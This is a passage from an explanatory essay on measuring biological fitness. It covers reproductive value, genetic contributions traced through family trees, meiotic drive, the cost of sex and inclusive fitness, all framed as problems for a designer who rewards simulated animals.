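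The hard part is choosing the classes and knowing their rates. A carrier of the grandchildless mutation has a reproductive value of zero, but the formula gives that answer only if someone has already put such carriers in a separate class. The weights also become wrong as the sex ratio changes. If every parent responded to a fourfold bonus for sons by having sons, males would soon be the more common sex and the bonus would reward the wrong choice.

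### What family trees show

Biologists have checked how much these blind spots matter in practice by comparing short counts with the genetic contributions that individuals went on to make.

Brommer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2004), in *Single-generation estimates of individual fitness as proxies for long-term genetic contribution*, traced collared flycatchers and Ural owls over more than two generations. When they counted fledglings, lifetime reproductive success correlated better with the number of gene copies in the later population than a growth-rate measure did. When they counted recruits, meaning young that had joined the breeding population, the two measures correlated equally well. They concluded that lifetime reproductive success is a valid and good estimate. Reid, Nietlisbach and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations, reproductive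 value, and short‐term metrics*, say that this tracing followed only mothers' lines and so probably missed many surviving gene copies.

Reid and colleagues had a much fuller family tree, for song sparrows on Mandarte, a small Canadian island. They tracked the descendants of 55 females and 84 males that hatched between 1992 and 1994 and reached adulthood. The tracking lasted 20 years, or about eight generations. They then assigned each original bird a unique imaginary allele and simulated its inheritance through the family tree 8,000 times. Each copy had a one in two chance of passing to each offspring. The average number of copies in the final year was the bird's expected genetic contribution.

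About 70 per cent of these adults contributed nothing, including many that had produced young. Lifespan had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the final contribution, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the number of young counted in the first few weeks of life and 0.6 to 0.7 for the number that reached age one. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half the variation. Growth-rate scores did no better than lifetime counts. The result was weaker for the sparrows on Lundy, where only counts of breeding offspring correlated significantly with long-run contribution.

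Counting only surviving offspring made less difference in people. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used records from two Swiss parishes to follow the descendants of 2,230 people for about ten generations.

| Count | Share of variation in long-run contribution explained |
|---|---|
| Lifespan | 13% |
| All children born | 28% |
| Children who reached adulthood | 32% |
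| Grandchildren | 57% |

The increase from 28 to 32 per cent is surprisingly small, given that infant mortality was high. Young and colleagues suggest that parents who lost a child often had another soon afterwards, which left the number who grew up much the same. The large increase comes from counting grandchildren. Part of it is automatic, because grandchildren are a generation closer to the final count and more of the luck has already happened.

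Spotted hyenas give a less trivial reason to count grandchildren. Daughters inherit their mother's social rank, and higher rank brings better access to food and dens, a benefit that a count of the mother's cubs leaves out. Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues (2026) studied 29 years of records from the Ngorongoro Crater in Tanzania in *The legacy of privilege*. They found that the number of grandchildren predicted expected genetic contribution better than the number of children did, in both sexes. In all eight clans, the female with the most living descendants had at some time held the top rank.

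### Whose survival is it?

Later counts predict better partly because they include what the offspring did for themselves, but this can distort the score. Suppose ordinary chicks have an even chance of growing up and then lay four eggs each, while a hardy kind always grows up but lays only 1.5 on average. From 100 eggs, the ordinary kind produces 50 adults and 200 new eggs, and the hardy kind produces 100 adults and 150 new eggs, so the ordinary kind is increasing faster. If the experimenter starts from eggs but finishes by counting grown chicks, the ordinary kind scores 100 and the hardy kind 150, because chick survival is counted twice, once for each generation.

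To avoid this, Jason Wolf and Michael Wade, among others, recommend measuring fitness from one fertilised egg to the next generation's fertilised eggs (zygote to zygote). A chick's survival then counts towards its own fitness, not its parent's. But as Alif and colleagues note, survival can also reflect the parent's behaviour, such as the care it gives, which is a case for crediting the parent. Sober extends the problem to animals that might look after their grandchildren. The effect of that care would show up only in the number of grandchildren that grow up.

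How a reward should count offspring depends on what the score is for. An experimenter who breeds from the top scorers should avoid counting survival twice, or animals that survive well but reproduce poorly will become the parents of the next round. When the score is used to train animals, the designer can safely reward both parent and chick for the chick's survival, since each animal's reward trains only that animal. A parent will not learn to feed its chicks from points that go only to the chicks.

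### The cost of waiting

Long-run contribution is closest to what selection acts on, but it is known far too late to reward the animal. In theory, expected contributions settle after roughly log₂ N generations in a population of N, or about 7 generations for 100 individuals and 13 for 10,000. Among the song sparrows on Mandarte, they took 12 or 13 years to settle, and no bird there lived past ten. Even an experimenter who breeds from the best individuals would have to record the whole family tree and wait for the contributions to settle.

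The result would also depend mostly on luck. Borger and colleagues simulated populations of about 1,000 in which all animals of the same age had the same prospects. After ten time steps, most animals had no descendants and a few had a great many. Averages over hundreds of animals were systematically wrong over short periods. Over long periods they were centred on the correct value but varied widely from run to run. In another simulation, bold animals had about twice the reproductive value of shy ones, but counting the descendants of 25 animals of each kind and age did not reveal the difference.

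Reproductive values calculated from birth and death rates did far better, and were accurate after a single time step. Borger and colleagues also let the animals' reproductive effort evolve, and it settled close to the predicted optimum of 0.5, even in runs where counting descendants had greatly overestimated or underestimated the value of older animals.

The designer of an artificial world has an advantage over a field biologist because the program can record every birth and death. It could use these records to estimate current birth and death rates, calculate reproductive values and reward each birth accordingly, without waiting for grandchildren. But the rates will change as the animals learn from these rewards, so the designer will have to keep recalculating the values.

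## What does a parent copy when two parents' genes are mixed?

A designer can use reproductive value to estimate how much a birth is likely to matter, but not to determine what the parent has reproduced. When a bacterium divides, each half has the original's genotype apart from any new mutations, so a point per offspring is also a point per copy. A mouse pup has a new genotype that combines randomly chosen alleles from each parent. If a mother's two alleles differ at just one place on each of her 20 pairs of chromosomes, she can produce about a million different kinds of egg. The instruction "maximise copies of yourself" is therefore easy to interpret for a bacterium but unclear for a mouse.

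Even when a parent clones itself, it can be unclear whether it has reproduced, and the copy may not be exact. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses dandelions, which can make seeds without sex. The biologist Daniel Janzen regarded all the dandelions descended from one fertilised egg as a single scattered plant, so a new dandelion would count as growth rather than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith objects that under this rule bacteria would hardly ever reproduce, although they plainly evolve. He also doubts that exact copies exist. By his estimate, a human cell division introduces about 1.8 new single-letter mutations, so two cells in one body that are each 40 divisions from their common ancestor would differ at about 144 places in their DNA. Counting only perfect copies would therefore give almost everyone a score of zero.

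### Half, a quarter, an eighth

A parent's expected share of the DNA is a half in a child, a quarter in a grandchild and 1/2^k in a descendant k generations later. After ten generations it is about 0.1%, so an animal scored on how closely its distant descendants resembled it could gain very little.

The total amount of its DNA does not have to shrink, though. In a population of constant size, parents average two children each, because every child has two parents. The lines of descent double each generation while the share in each one halves, so the average parent's DNA still adds up to one whole genome, spread over more and more animals.

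It doesn't spread evenly, because DNA passes down in blocks. Agranat-Tamir, Mooney and Rosenberg (2024), in *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations in members of an admixed population*, give a formula for people. The half of a person's genome that came from the mother consists of 22 chromosomes, leaving aside the sex chromosomes, and each further generation back adds about 33 breaks. So k generations back it lies in about 22 + 33(k − 1) pieces, which came from 2^(k−1) ancestors on the mother's side. The average number of pieces per ancestor is

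λ = [22 + 33(k − 1)] / 2^(k−1),

and the chance that a particular ancestor supplied at least one piece is about 1 − e^(−λ).

| Generations back | Pieces | Ancestors on one side | Chance that one of them left any DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 253 | 128 | 86% |
| 10 | 319 | 512 | 46% |
| 16 | 517 | 32,768 | 1.6% |

Agranat-Tamir and her co-authors use these figures to check an old remark that a descendant of the poet Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably has some of his genes, while a descendant of Shakespeare, born in 1564, probably has none. *How many genetic ancestors do I have* (2013), a post on a population genetics blog, shows that the same approximation matches simulations based on real recombination data well. Twenty generations back, a family tree has more than a million places, but only about 1,300 of the ancestors in them contributed any DNA.

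Those are the odds for one descendant. A parent with thousands of descendants is much less likely to leave no DNA in any of them, but it can happen. *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations* (Gravel and Steel, 2014) uses "super-ghost" for someone who is an ancestor of everyone alive but left DNA to none of them. In its model, the population stays the same size and each individual's two parents are random members of the previous generation. About 20 per cent of individuals end up with no descendants, and the rest become ancestors of everyone. The first super-ghosts appeared after 12 generations in populations of 20, and after 21 generations in populations of 4,000. In large populations, about 0.5 per cent of individuals were super-ghosts after 100 generations. In populations of 2,500, the figure reached 1.8 per cent after 2,500 generations. All the super-ghosts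 had very few descendants for many generations at the start, when the little DNA they had passed on was easily lost.

The percentages are small, but Gravel and Steel also proved that they approach 80 per cent in the long run if the population is large enough. Each place in the DNA eventually traces back to a single ancestor, and a genome has a limited number of places, so only a limited number of ancestors can contribute to it. A designer who rewarded individuals for being ancestors would therefore give the full reward to some who had passed on no DNA.

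### The best genotype may not breed true

A designer can reward parents for having the best genotype, but their children may not inherit it. The sickle-cell allele is an example. People with one copy have good protection against severe malaria and are usually healthy, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, carriers of a single copy do best. But when two carriers have children, on average only half of the children are carriers, while a quarter have no copy and a quarter have two.

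Suppose carriers have a fitness (relative chance of surviving to breed) of 1, people with no copy have 0.9, and people with two copies have 0.1. The children of two carriers have an average fitness of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.75. The children of two non-carriers average 0.9, and those of a carrier and a non-carrier average 0.95. An experimenter who bred only from the fittest individuals would always pair two carriers, whose children have the lowest average fitness of the three pairings.

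With these numbers, natural selection stops making the sickle-cell allele more common once it makes up 10 per cent of the alleles of that gene. Only 18 per cent of newborns are then carriers, who have the best genotype, and 81 per cent have the second best. Further selection can't improve on this while people mate at random. If carriers could clone themselves, all their children would be carriers.

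### Whose fitness is it?

In this example a carrier's success depends partly on its partner. Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1987 that sexual reproduction could undermine the practice of treating fitness as a property of one individual. She observed that biologists write as if an organism reproduced by itself, even when discussing species that need two parents. She thought this language helped them locate the causes of evolution inside the individual organism. In her view, conventions of method kept the language in place, hid many of the problems it created and made the rest harder to solve.

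*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues, 2013) reports numbers that fit her argument well. Some of the mice carried a block of genes called the t haplotype, which kills embryos that inherit it from both parents. Carrier females had litters of about seven pups with non-carrier males and about four with carrier males, so the number of pups a carrier female produces depends partly on her mate.

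The usual solution is to average over possible mates. If 10 per cent of males are carriers and she mates at random, she can expect 6.7 pups per litter, and if 60 per cent are carriers she can expect 5.2. But these figures depend on her population as well as on her, and mating may not be random. Lindholm and colleagues used genetic tests to identify fathers in the barn near Zurich from which the mice came. Carrier males fathered about 46 per cent of the carrier females' offspring, after a correction for dead embryos, and 64 per cent of the other females' offspring. So the average has to use the matings that actually happen.

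Byerly, in *Fitness As a Function*, separates two meanings of fitness that conflict in Keller's argument. Population geneticists measure the actual relative rate at which a genotype increases, whereas Darwin's meaning was closer to how well adapted an organism is. Byerly wasn't replying to Keller, but the distinction suggests a reply. A mouse can be well adapted whoever it mates with, even though its genotype's rate of increase depends on the whole population.

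Another possible reply is that reproduction never required copying. Godfrey-Smith describes the ordinary idea of reproduction as particular parents causing a new individual of broadly the same kind to exist, and even "the same kind" must be read loosely. A fern's spores grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants that look nothing like it, and whose offspring are ferns again. He thinks sex makes it easier to recognise a new individual, since a child can't be a mere continuation of both its parents.

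Keller seems right that the number of offspring does not measure a property of one animal alone. This is a serious problem for a biologist who wants to explain an organism's success by its own properties. It matters less for a reward, because a learning agent can be rewarded for an outcome that depends on its partner, and may learn to choose a better partner.

### Counting the gene instead

Sex passes most alleles on intact, so alleles are more natural to count than genotypes. The review *Selfish genetic elements* calls this the gene's-eye view of evolution.

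Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two alleles an even chance of getting into a given egg or sperm. Meiotic drive is any process that lets one allele do better than that. The best-known example is the t haplotype, which occupies about a third of mouse chromosome 17 and is kept from being broken up by four inverted stretches of DNA. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) explain how it works in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*. A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without t, but the haplotype produces a poison that damages sperm tails and an antidote that protects the sperm carrying t.

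In laboratory crosses by Lindholm and colleagues, carrier fathers passed t to 89.7 per cent of 175 pups born to non-carrier mothers. Carrier mothers passed it to 51.8 per cent of 203 pups, because t does not affect eggs. When both parents were carriers, litters were about 40 per cent smaller. The researchers examined the mothers' wombs after birth and found that about as many embryos had implanted as in other matings, so the missing pups had died before birth.

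The t allele can spread anyway because mice pass it on more often than an ordinary allele. If males pass it on 90 per cent of the time and females 50 per cent, the average is 70 per cent rather than 50. While t is rare and carriers seldom mate with each other, its frequency therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. It would still increase if carriers had a quarter fewer offspring than other mice. As it becomes common, more embryos inherit two copies and die. In the standard model, t settles at a third of all the alleles at its position on the chromosome, and two thirds of adult mice carry it. At that point a fifth of all embryos die, so t has gained copies while doing serious harm to its carriers and the population.

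In wild populations t is rarer than this, at 5 to 15 per cent, and in the barn population its frequency fell over five and a half years. Manser and colleagues think the reason may be that females often mate with more than one male. The poison leaves a carrier male with only about 56 per cent as much working sperm as a non-carrier, which puts him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's. In their model, though, the shortage of sperm alone reduced the number of carriers by only about 20 per cent, even if every female mated twice. For this explanation to hold, the carriers' remaining sperm must also be poorer competitors.

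*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a review of the field, concludes that drive like the t haplotype's is more common and widespread than biologists used to think. Other genes get the same advantage by different means. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* describes homing endonucleases, genes that turn a carrier of one copy into a carrier of two, so that nearly every offspring inherits the gene. Biologists have built artificial gene drives on this principle, partly in the hope of spreading chosen genes through wild mosquitoes.

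Drive may reduce the number of copies left by genes elsewhere in the same animal. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* notes that costly drive creates selection for ways to suppress it. If two carrier mice conceive seven embryos, 45 per cent die with 90 per cent drive, leaving about 3.9. Without drive, 25 per cent die, leaving about 5.3. A father's allele on another chromosome reaches half of the survivors on average either way, so it leaves about 1.9 copies with drive and 2.6 without. An allele that switched off the drive would therefore leave more copies in these litters, but t would lose its advantage in litters with non-carrier mothers. A designer who wants to reward a mouse for spreading its genes would have to decide which genes to count.

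### Mayr's objection

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr objected to counting genes at all, because selection never acts on an isolated gene. An allele shares a body with thousands of others, and it is the whole animal that starves, freezes or finds a mate.

Supporters of the gene's-eye view agree about the animal, but reply with the distinction between replicators and vehicles. The philosopher David Hull used the word "interactor" for something that deals with its surroundings in a way that affects which replicators leave more copies. Mayr disliked this word too, and wrote in 1997 that interacting is not conspicuous in a process that consists of elimination. But an animal that dies of cold has interacted with its surroundings, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, Mayr's objection is hard to understand given how Hull had defined the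 term.

The sickle-cell allele is a harder case for the gene's-eye view. With the earlier numbers, when the allele is at 1 per cent it nearly always occurs in carriers, and its average fitness is 0.99, against 0.90 for the alternative. At 50 per cent, its average fitness is 0.55 and the alternative's is 0.95, even though the allele is chemically the same. Sober and Lewontin used this example in 1982 to argue that the average fitnesses of single alleles describe the result of selection, while the differences between genotypes explain it. Defenders of the gene-centred view reply that other alleles are part of a gene's environment, and that an animal's fitness also changes when its environment does.

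Both descriptions predict the same frequencies, so the sickle-cell case can't settle the dispute. The t haplotype is more informative because competition among a father's sperm, rather than differences between whole mice, explains why nine in ten of his pups inherit t. Mayr is still right that genes aren't directly exposed to selection, since the poison works by damaging sperm tails, but that doesn't mean selection always acts on the animal. His objection also matters to a designer because an animal can learn from a reward and an allele can't, so even a score that counts alleles has to go to the animal.

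### The twofold cost of sex

The score could be the total number of copies of all the animal's alleles in the next generation. This avoids choosing between t and its rival, because each pup gets exactly one of the father's two alleles at every place, and the total is the same whichever one it inherits. But this score makes sex look like a mistake, because a mother who has four young with a mate passes on half her genes to each, while one who clones herself four times passes on all of them each time.

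Evolutionary biologists face the same puzzle. *On Recognising the Paradox of Sex* (2016) explains that in many species half of the offspring are males, which contribute only genes. If a mutant female could reproduce without sex and still have as many young, all of them asexual females, her line would grow twice as fast. If she started as one female among a million and the sexual population stayed the same size, her line would catch up in 20 generations.

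The doubling assumes that males don't help rear the young. If a father's care lets the mother rear twice as many young, she has as many daughters as a female who clones herself and rears her young alone. But many species reproduce sexually without any care from fathers, so such care can't be the whole answer.

Most explanations of why sex is still common rely on the same mixing that made copying so hard to define. Sex can bring together in one child two useful mutations that arose in different lines, while a clone with one of them can gain the other only if it arises again in its own line. Sex can also remove harmful mutations. If each parent has one copy of a different harmful mutation, on separate chromosomes, a quarter of their young inherit neither, while a clone passes its mutation to all its descendants. Sex may also help against parasites, since a parasite adapted to one common genotype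 can infect a whole clone but may do worse against a varied brood. Biologists still disagree about how much each of these benefits matters, and they often take generations to build up, while the clone's advantage starts at once. Some species may also be unable to switch to asexual reproduction. Mammal embryos, for example, need certain genes that are active only when they come from the father.

Dawkins argued in 1976 that the puzzle comes from thinking of an individual as maximising the number of its own genes. If a gene for sexual reproduction benefits from sex, he wrote, it doesn't matter whether the animal's other genes do. This seems to move the problem from individuals to genes more than solve it, because a gene for cloning would also double its numbers relative to a gene for sex, and something still has to offset that advantage.

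A simulated animal that could either mate or clone itself, and was rewarded for gene copies in the next generation, would learn to clone itself. It would die before parasites or accumulated mutations harmed its descendants. Counting copies in the distant future would in principle include these effects, but the count would be delayed and affected by luck. If cloning were forbidden and the score measured how many of the animal's alleles each child carried, a smaller loophole would remain. Young produced with a full sibling would carry about three quarters of the animal's alleles on average, so the score would encourage inbreeding.

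### Which copies can be counted

A score for copies of the whole genotype makes sense only for animals that clone themselves, and even then it has to allow for mutations. A score for copies of a single allele can be exact, but if the designer chose the t allele, it would reward a mouse for disabling its own sperm.

For a sexual animal, the most workable meaning is an average over its genes. This involves picking a place in its DNA at random, marking one of the two alleles there, and counting the copies of that allele in some later generation. Reid and colleagues measured this by following imaginary alleles through the sparrows' family tree. A child counts for a half and a grandchild for a quarter, and an ancestor that left no DNA scores zero. The designer still has to choose the generation and decide whether cloning is allowed. The marked allele's origin also matters, because if the animal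 inherited it from its mother, its sister may have a copy too, and the sister's young can carry that copy forward even if the animal has no young of its own.

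## Does adding relatives' offspring repair the count?

If an animal's sister may carry a copy of its marked allele, a score can credit the animal for young it helps her rear. In a 1955 passage that Birch quotes in *Kin Selection*, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a child, at a one in ten risk of drowning. The carrier's own child or sibling has an even chance of sharing the gene, so these rescues save five copies for each one lost. The ratio is 2.5 for a nephew or grandchild, 1.25 for a first cousin, and about 0.6 for a cousin's child, so rescuing a cousin's child would tend to make the gene rarer. Haldane wrote that he had twice pulled people out of the water and had no time for such sums, but the gene's spread doesn't depend on anyone doing them. He thought it could spread wherever most of the children nearby were close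 relatives of the rescuer.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Suppose an act costs the actor c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring. An allele that promotes the act has frequency p in the population, a higher frequency p_A among actors, and p_R among the relatives they help. Extra offspring raise the allele's share only if the parent that gains them carries it more often than average, so the share rises if

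b(p_R − p) − c(p_A − p) > 0.

A relative's genes are, on average, a mixture. A fraction r of them are copies of the actor's genes through recent common ancestors, and the rest are like a random draw from the population. Therefore p_R = r p_A + (1 − r)p, which means that p_R − p = r(p_A − p). Substituting this gives (rb − c)(p_A − p) > 0, and since p_A is higher than p, the condition is

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, where r is relatedness. The random part of the mixture drops out because it adds alleles in the proportions the population already has. Hamilton called its contribution the diluting effect, which changes the speed of selection but not its direction.

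For full siblings r is a half, because whichever parent gave an animal a particular allele had an even chance of giving the same one to its sibling. For first cousins r is ½ × ½ × ½, or an eighth, because the allele must have come from the parent through whom they are related, that parent's sibling must have it too, and the sibling must have passed it on, each with an even chance. Suppose an animal gives up two young so that a relative can rear five more. If the relative is a full sister, the result is 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, and the tendency to help spreads. If she is a cousin, it is 0.125 × 5 − 2, or about −1.4, and the tendency disappears. In Hamilton's model, an animal would not die to save one relative but would die to save "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins".

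The rule also limits selfishness. It favours taking food from a full sibling only if the taker gains more than half as many young as the sibling loses. A male lion that kills a stranger's cubs loses almost nothing by this measure, because r is close to zero. A sterile worker bee has no young to lose, so c is zero. The rule favours her dying to defend the hive if her death adds more to her relatives' reproduction than her work would have added had she lived.

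### Why raw similarity will not do as relatedness

A programmer could easily compare two genotypes and use the fraction of matching genes as r. Suppose simulated animals carry one allele per gene, every gene has two equally common alleles, and a child takes each gene from either parent at random. Two strangers match at half their genes by chance. A child matches a given parent at all the genes it took from that parent and at half of the others, so the matching fraction is 0.75.

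With these numbers as r, an animal should give up one offspring whenever a stranger gains three, because 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, which is positive. But the stranger's extra young carry the helping allele no more often than anyone else's, so they don't raise its frequency, and the allele declines because the helper has one fewer offspring.

To correct this, the programmer can subtract the match expected between strangers and rescale so that a perfect match still counts as 1:

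(0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

A stranger now counts as zero and a child as a half. The correction also works when one allele is more common than the other. If every gene has one allele at 90 per cent and another at 10 per cent, a stranger matches with probability 0.82 and a child with probability 0.91, so the child's corrected value is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is again 0.5.

*Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) gives the general formula for relatedness at a single allele as (p_R − p) / (p_A − p), where p is the allele's frequency in the population, p_R its frequency among recipients and p_A its frequency among actors. If the frequency is 20 per cent in the population, 60 per cent among recipients and 100 per cent among actors, relatedness is 0.4 / 0.8, or a half. Relatedness can be negative when recipients carry the allele less often than average.

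Family trees are the more familiar way to find r, but they have no natural starting point. All living things share an ancestor, so tracing far enough back gives every pair a relatedness of 1. An artificial world that starts from a single ancestor would have this problem almost at once. Comparing everyone with the current average avoids the problem, but it requires complete records of genotypes and of who helped whom. Grafen remarks that such records are unlikely to exist outside computer simulations.

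### Counting each offspring once

Under Hamilton's rule, an individual's behaviour should increase a quantity he called inclusive fitness. He started with the number of adult offspring the individual produces and removed the effects of harm and help from its social environment. He then added the harm and benefit the individual causes to its neighbours' fitness, multiplied by relatedness: 1 for a clone, a half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling, an eighth for a cousin and zero where the relationship is negligible.

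People often leave out the removal. Suppose three full sisters would each rear six young alone. Each helps the other two, which reduces her own brood by three in total and lets each of them rear two more. When all three help, each rears 6 − 3 + 4 = 7.

| What counts for one sister | None of them helps | All three help |
|---|---|---|
| Her own young | 6 | 7 |
| Her own young, plus half of all her sisters' young | 12 | 14 |
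| Her own young, plus half of those owed to her help | 6 | 9 |
| Hamilton's inclusive fitness | 6 | 5 |

Adding half of all the sisters' young is the crudest mistake. Each young animal counts once for its mother and a half for each of two aunts, so the family's 21 young count as 42. The score in the next row adds only the nieces and nephews that a sister's help produced, but it still overcounts, because 12 of the 21 young are owed to help and each of these counts once for its mother and a half for the helper. According to Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Grafen warned in 1982 that this second score was "a common misdefinition of inclusive fitness". Hamilton's version counts only the three young that each sister produced without help, plus half of the four that her help added to her sisters' broods, for a total of five.

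Only Hamilton's score predicts selection correctly. The others all make helping look worthwhile. While the helping allele is rare, a carrier's sister has only a 50% chance of carrying it too, so on average a carrier gets help from one sister, not two. The carrier therefore rears 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 young, while most non-carriers rear six, and the allele declines. This calculation counts the help that carriers receive, instead of the help they give, which Hamilton's score counts. *How to make an inclusive-fitness model* explains that the two methods make the same predictions under standard assumptions. It also quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith on how hard inclusive fitness is to calculate.

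### Do organisms maximise it?

Many behavioural biologists assume that natural selection produces organisms that act as if maximising their inclusive fitness. Hamilton argued for something close to this, but his proof had gaps. He showed that average inclusive fitness always rises when animals only help one another. When they can also do harm, selection pushes the average towards a local peak but may overshoot it. His model also assumed weak selection and didn't apply to new mutations, which a sibling may not share.

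Grafen's 2006 paper gives a more explicit argument. It assumes that every individual has the same set of possible strategies and assigns each strategy an expected inclusive fitness, relative to the population average. A strategy can depend on what the animal notices. In one example, an animal can eat or hide. Eating has a payoff of 1.05 if a predator is far away and 0.84 if it is near, while hiding always has a payoff of 0.90. The animal does best by eating unless the chance that the predator is near exceeds 71 per cent. An animal with the best strategy behaves as if it knew that chance, whether or not it can represent probabilities.

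Grafen then proved several links between individuals' strategies and gene frequencies. If every individual uses the best available strategy, selection does not change gene frequencies on average, and no mutant strategy can spread. If all do equally well but a better strategy is available, gene frequencies still do not change on average, though a mutant with the better strategy would spread. If some individuals do better than others, alleles associated with higher inclusive fitness become more common. Even so, average inclusive fitness may not rise over time, because genetic complications can prevent it.

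These results depend on strong assumptions. Effects on an individual's offspring must add up, so that two helpers together achieve the sum of what each would achieve alone. The effect of an act must depend only on the actor, which Grafen calls actor's control. All individuals must face the same problems on average, and the payoff of a strategy must not depend on how common it is. Grafen accepts that additivity is generally unrealistic, and writes that nobody has settled how to define inclusive fitness without it.

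Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) based their criticism in *Limitations of inclusive fitness* on this point. A queen ant's reproduction may require several groups of specialised workers acting together, and experiments with cooperating microbes have found non-additive effects. More than 100 biologists had signed a statement that inclusive fitness was as general as natural selection. Allen and his co-authors traced this claim to a statistical version of Hamilton's rule, in which b and c come from fitting a straight-line model to offspring numbers that have already been recorded. This version always agrees with the change in the allele's frequency, but only because b and c are calculated from data that already contain that change.

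The fitted numbers can also be misleading. In one example, a jealous individual attacks a neighbour that has five offspring, reducing the neighbour's total to four and the attacker's from one to zero. The victim still has more offspring than average, so having a jealous neighbour correlates with high fitness, and the calculation classifies the attack as costly cooperation.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, separates claims that the two sides had conflated. Both accept kin selection, the process in which interactions between relatives affect what evolves. Birch agrees with the critics about why the statistical version of Hamilton's rule is true of any population, and he agrees that it neither predicts change nor identifies its causes. He still finds it useful for sorting explanations. For example, if a trait spreads although it reduces its bearers' own reproduction, then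 either relatives benefit or something other than selection between organisms is causing the spread.

van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, adds that there are many such rules, one for each statistical model of how genes affect fitness, and that all of them are always true. In one simulated population, fitness depended only on the square of a genetic score, yet the straight-line version reported a linear effect of 0.984 where the real one was zero. A sign that a rule fits its population is that its b and c stay the same when the mix of genotypes changes. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on this work, sees a framework for cooperation with non-additive effects taking shape.

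Birch accepts that additivity and actor's control, the assumptions behind treating inclusive fitness as a property of one organism, are rarely exactly true. For example, a bird that gives an alarm call reveals where it is, so it may gain less from other birds' calls. But suppose a mutation raises the chance of calling by only 0.01. Its separate effects on the caller and its neighbours are proportional to 0.01. The non-additive effect requires two birds with the mutation to interact, so it is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, which is small enough to ignore. Birch therefore defends inclusive fitness as a standard for judging whether a small change is an improvement, but he doubts that organisms generally reach the maximum.

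That seems a reasonable resolution for adaptations that evolved in small steps. It is not yet known whether most did, since large mutations may matter more when a population is far from its optimum. The approximation may also fail when a learning agent changes its behaviour a great deal at once.

### When effects do not add up

The first problem with counting relatives' offspring is how to divide the credit for them. Fromhage and Jennions describe a species in which reproduction requires exactly one breeder and one helper, who together rear two young. If each animal gets credit for both young, every offspring is counted twice. Hamilton's definition seems to require removing the breeder's young from its score because they depended on help. The breeder then scores zero, and a helper that is its full sibling scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. By this measure every animal should prefer to help, although breeders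 pass on more genes. Splitting the credit evenly makes the total right, but it doesn't describe what either animal's choice achieves, since both young would be lost if either animal left.

The value of an act can also depend on what others are doing. In another of their examples, siblings meet in pairs. Helping costs 1 and gives the sibling 10, but if both help, they get in each other's way and neither benefits. When the sibling doesn't help, helping is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. When the sibling does help, helping in return costs 1 and also forfeits the 10 that the animal was about to receive, for a total of −11. If x is the chance that the sibling helps, the average value is

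4(1 − x) − 11x = 4 − 15x,

which is positive only while x is below 27 per cent. So neither helping nor refusing is better in general. As selection makes helping more common, it changes which choice is better, and a fixed score for each behaviour can't keep up.

Relatedness makes this harder still, because an allele that changes one animal's behaviour may change its sibling's too. Suppose carriers of the helping allele always help. If both siblings are carriers, each loses 1 and gets nothing. If only one is, the carrier loses 1 and the non-carrier gets 10. Carriers end up worse off in every case, so the allele disappears. But if an allele causes animals to help only a younger sibling, the two never help each other at once. An older carrier loses 1 and gives 10 to its sibling. While the allele is rare, that sibling has an even chance of carrying it, so the allele gains 4 on average each time.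 The payoffs are the same for both alleles, yet one disappears and the other spreads, which a formula based only on the animals' behaviour and its payoffs would miss.

### From genes to organisms

Fromhage and Jennions argue that there is a general answer if we count copies of a particular imagined gene. This reference gene is present in the animal, rare in the population, fairly inherited and hardly ever expressed. Because it is fairly inherited, it benefits from the same behaviour as most of the animal's other genes, unlike the t haplotype, which benefits from disabling sperm. Because it is hardly ever expressed, it can change what one animal does without changing what its relatives do at the same time. An animal's success is then the number of copies of this gene that exist because the animal exists. That number is proportional to the animal's own offspring plus its effects on relatives'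 offspring, weighted by relatedness, with nothing removed.

This is the definition Grafen warned against, and Fromhage and Jennions call it folk inclusive fitness. They avoid the double counting by comparing an animal's score when it helps with its own score when it doesn't. If one of the three sisters stops helping while the other two continue, she rears 6 + 4 = 10 young, which gives her a score of 10. If she helps, she scores 9. Helping therefore lowers her score by one, as it does in Hamilton's version, where she scores 6 without helping and 5 with it. The earlier mistake was to compare her 9 with the 6 of a sister in a family where nobody helps.

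Their case that real organisms maximise this quantity rests partly on stability. If an animal could do better by behaving differently, a rarely expressed mutation that made it do so would spread, so no population is stable until its members do the best they can in their surroundings. They also expect that when genes gain at the expense of the rest of the genome, mutations that suppress them will spread. Both arguments concern the long run and depend on suitable mutations arising. Maximising also doesn't guarantee stability. Where cooperation works only if both partners do it, a mutation that changes both at once can spread even though neither would gain by changing alone.

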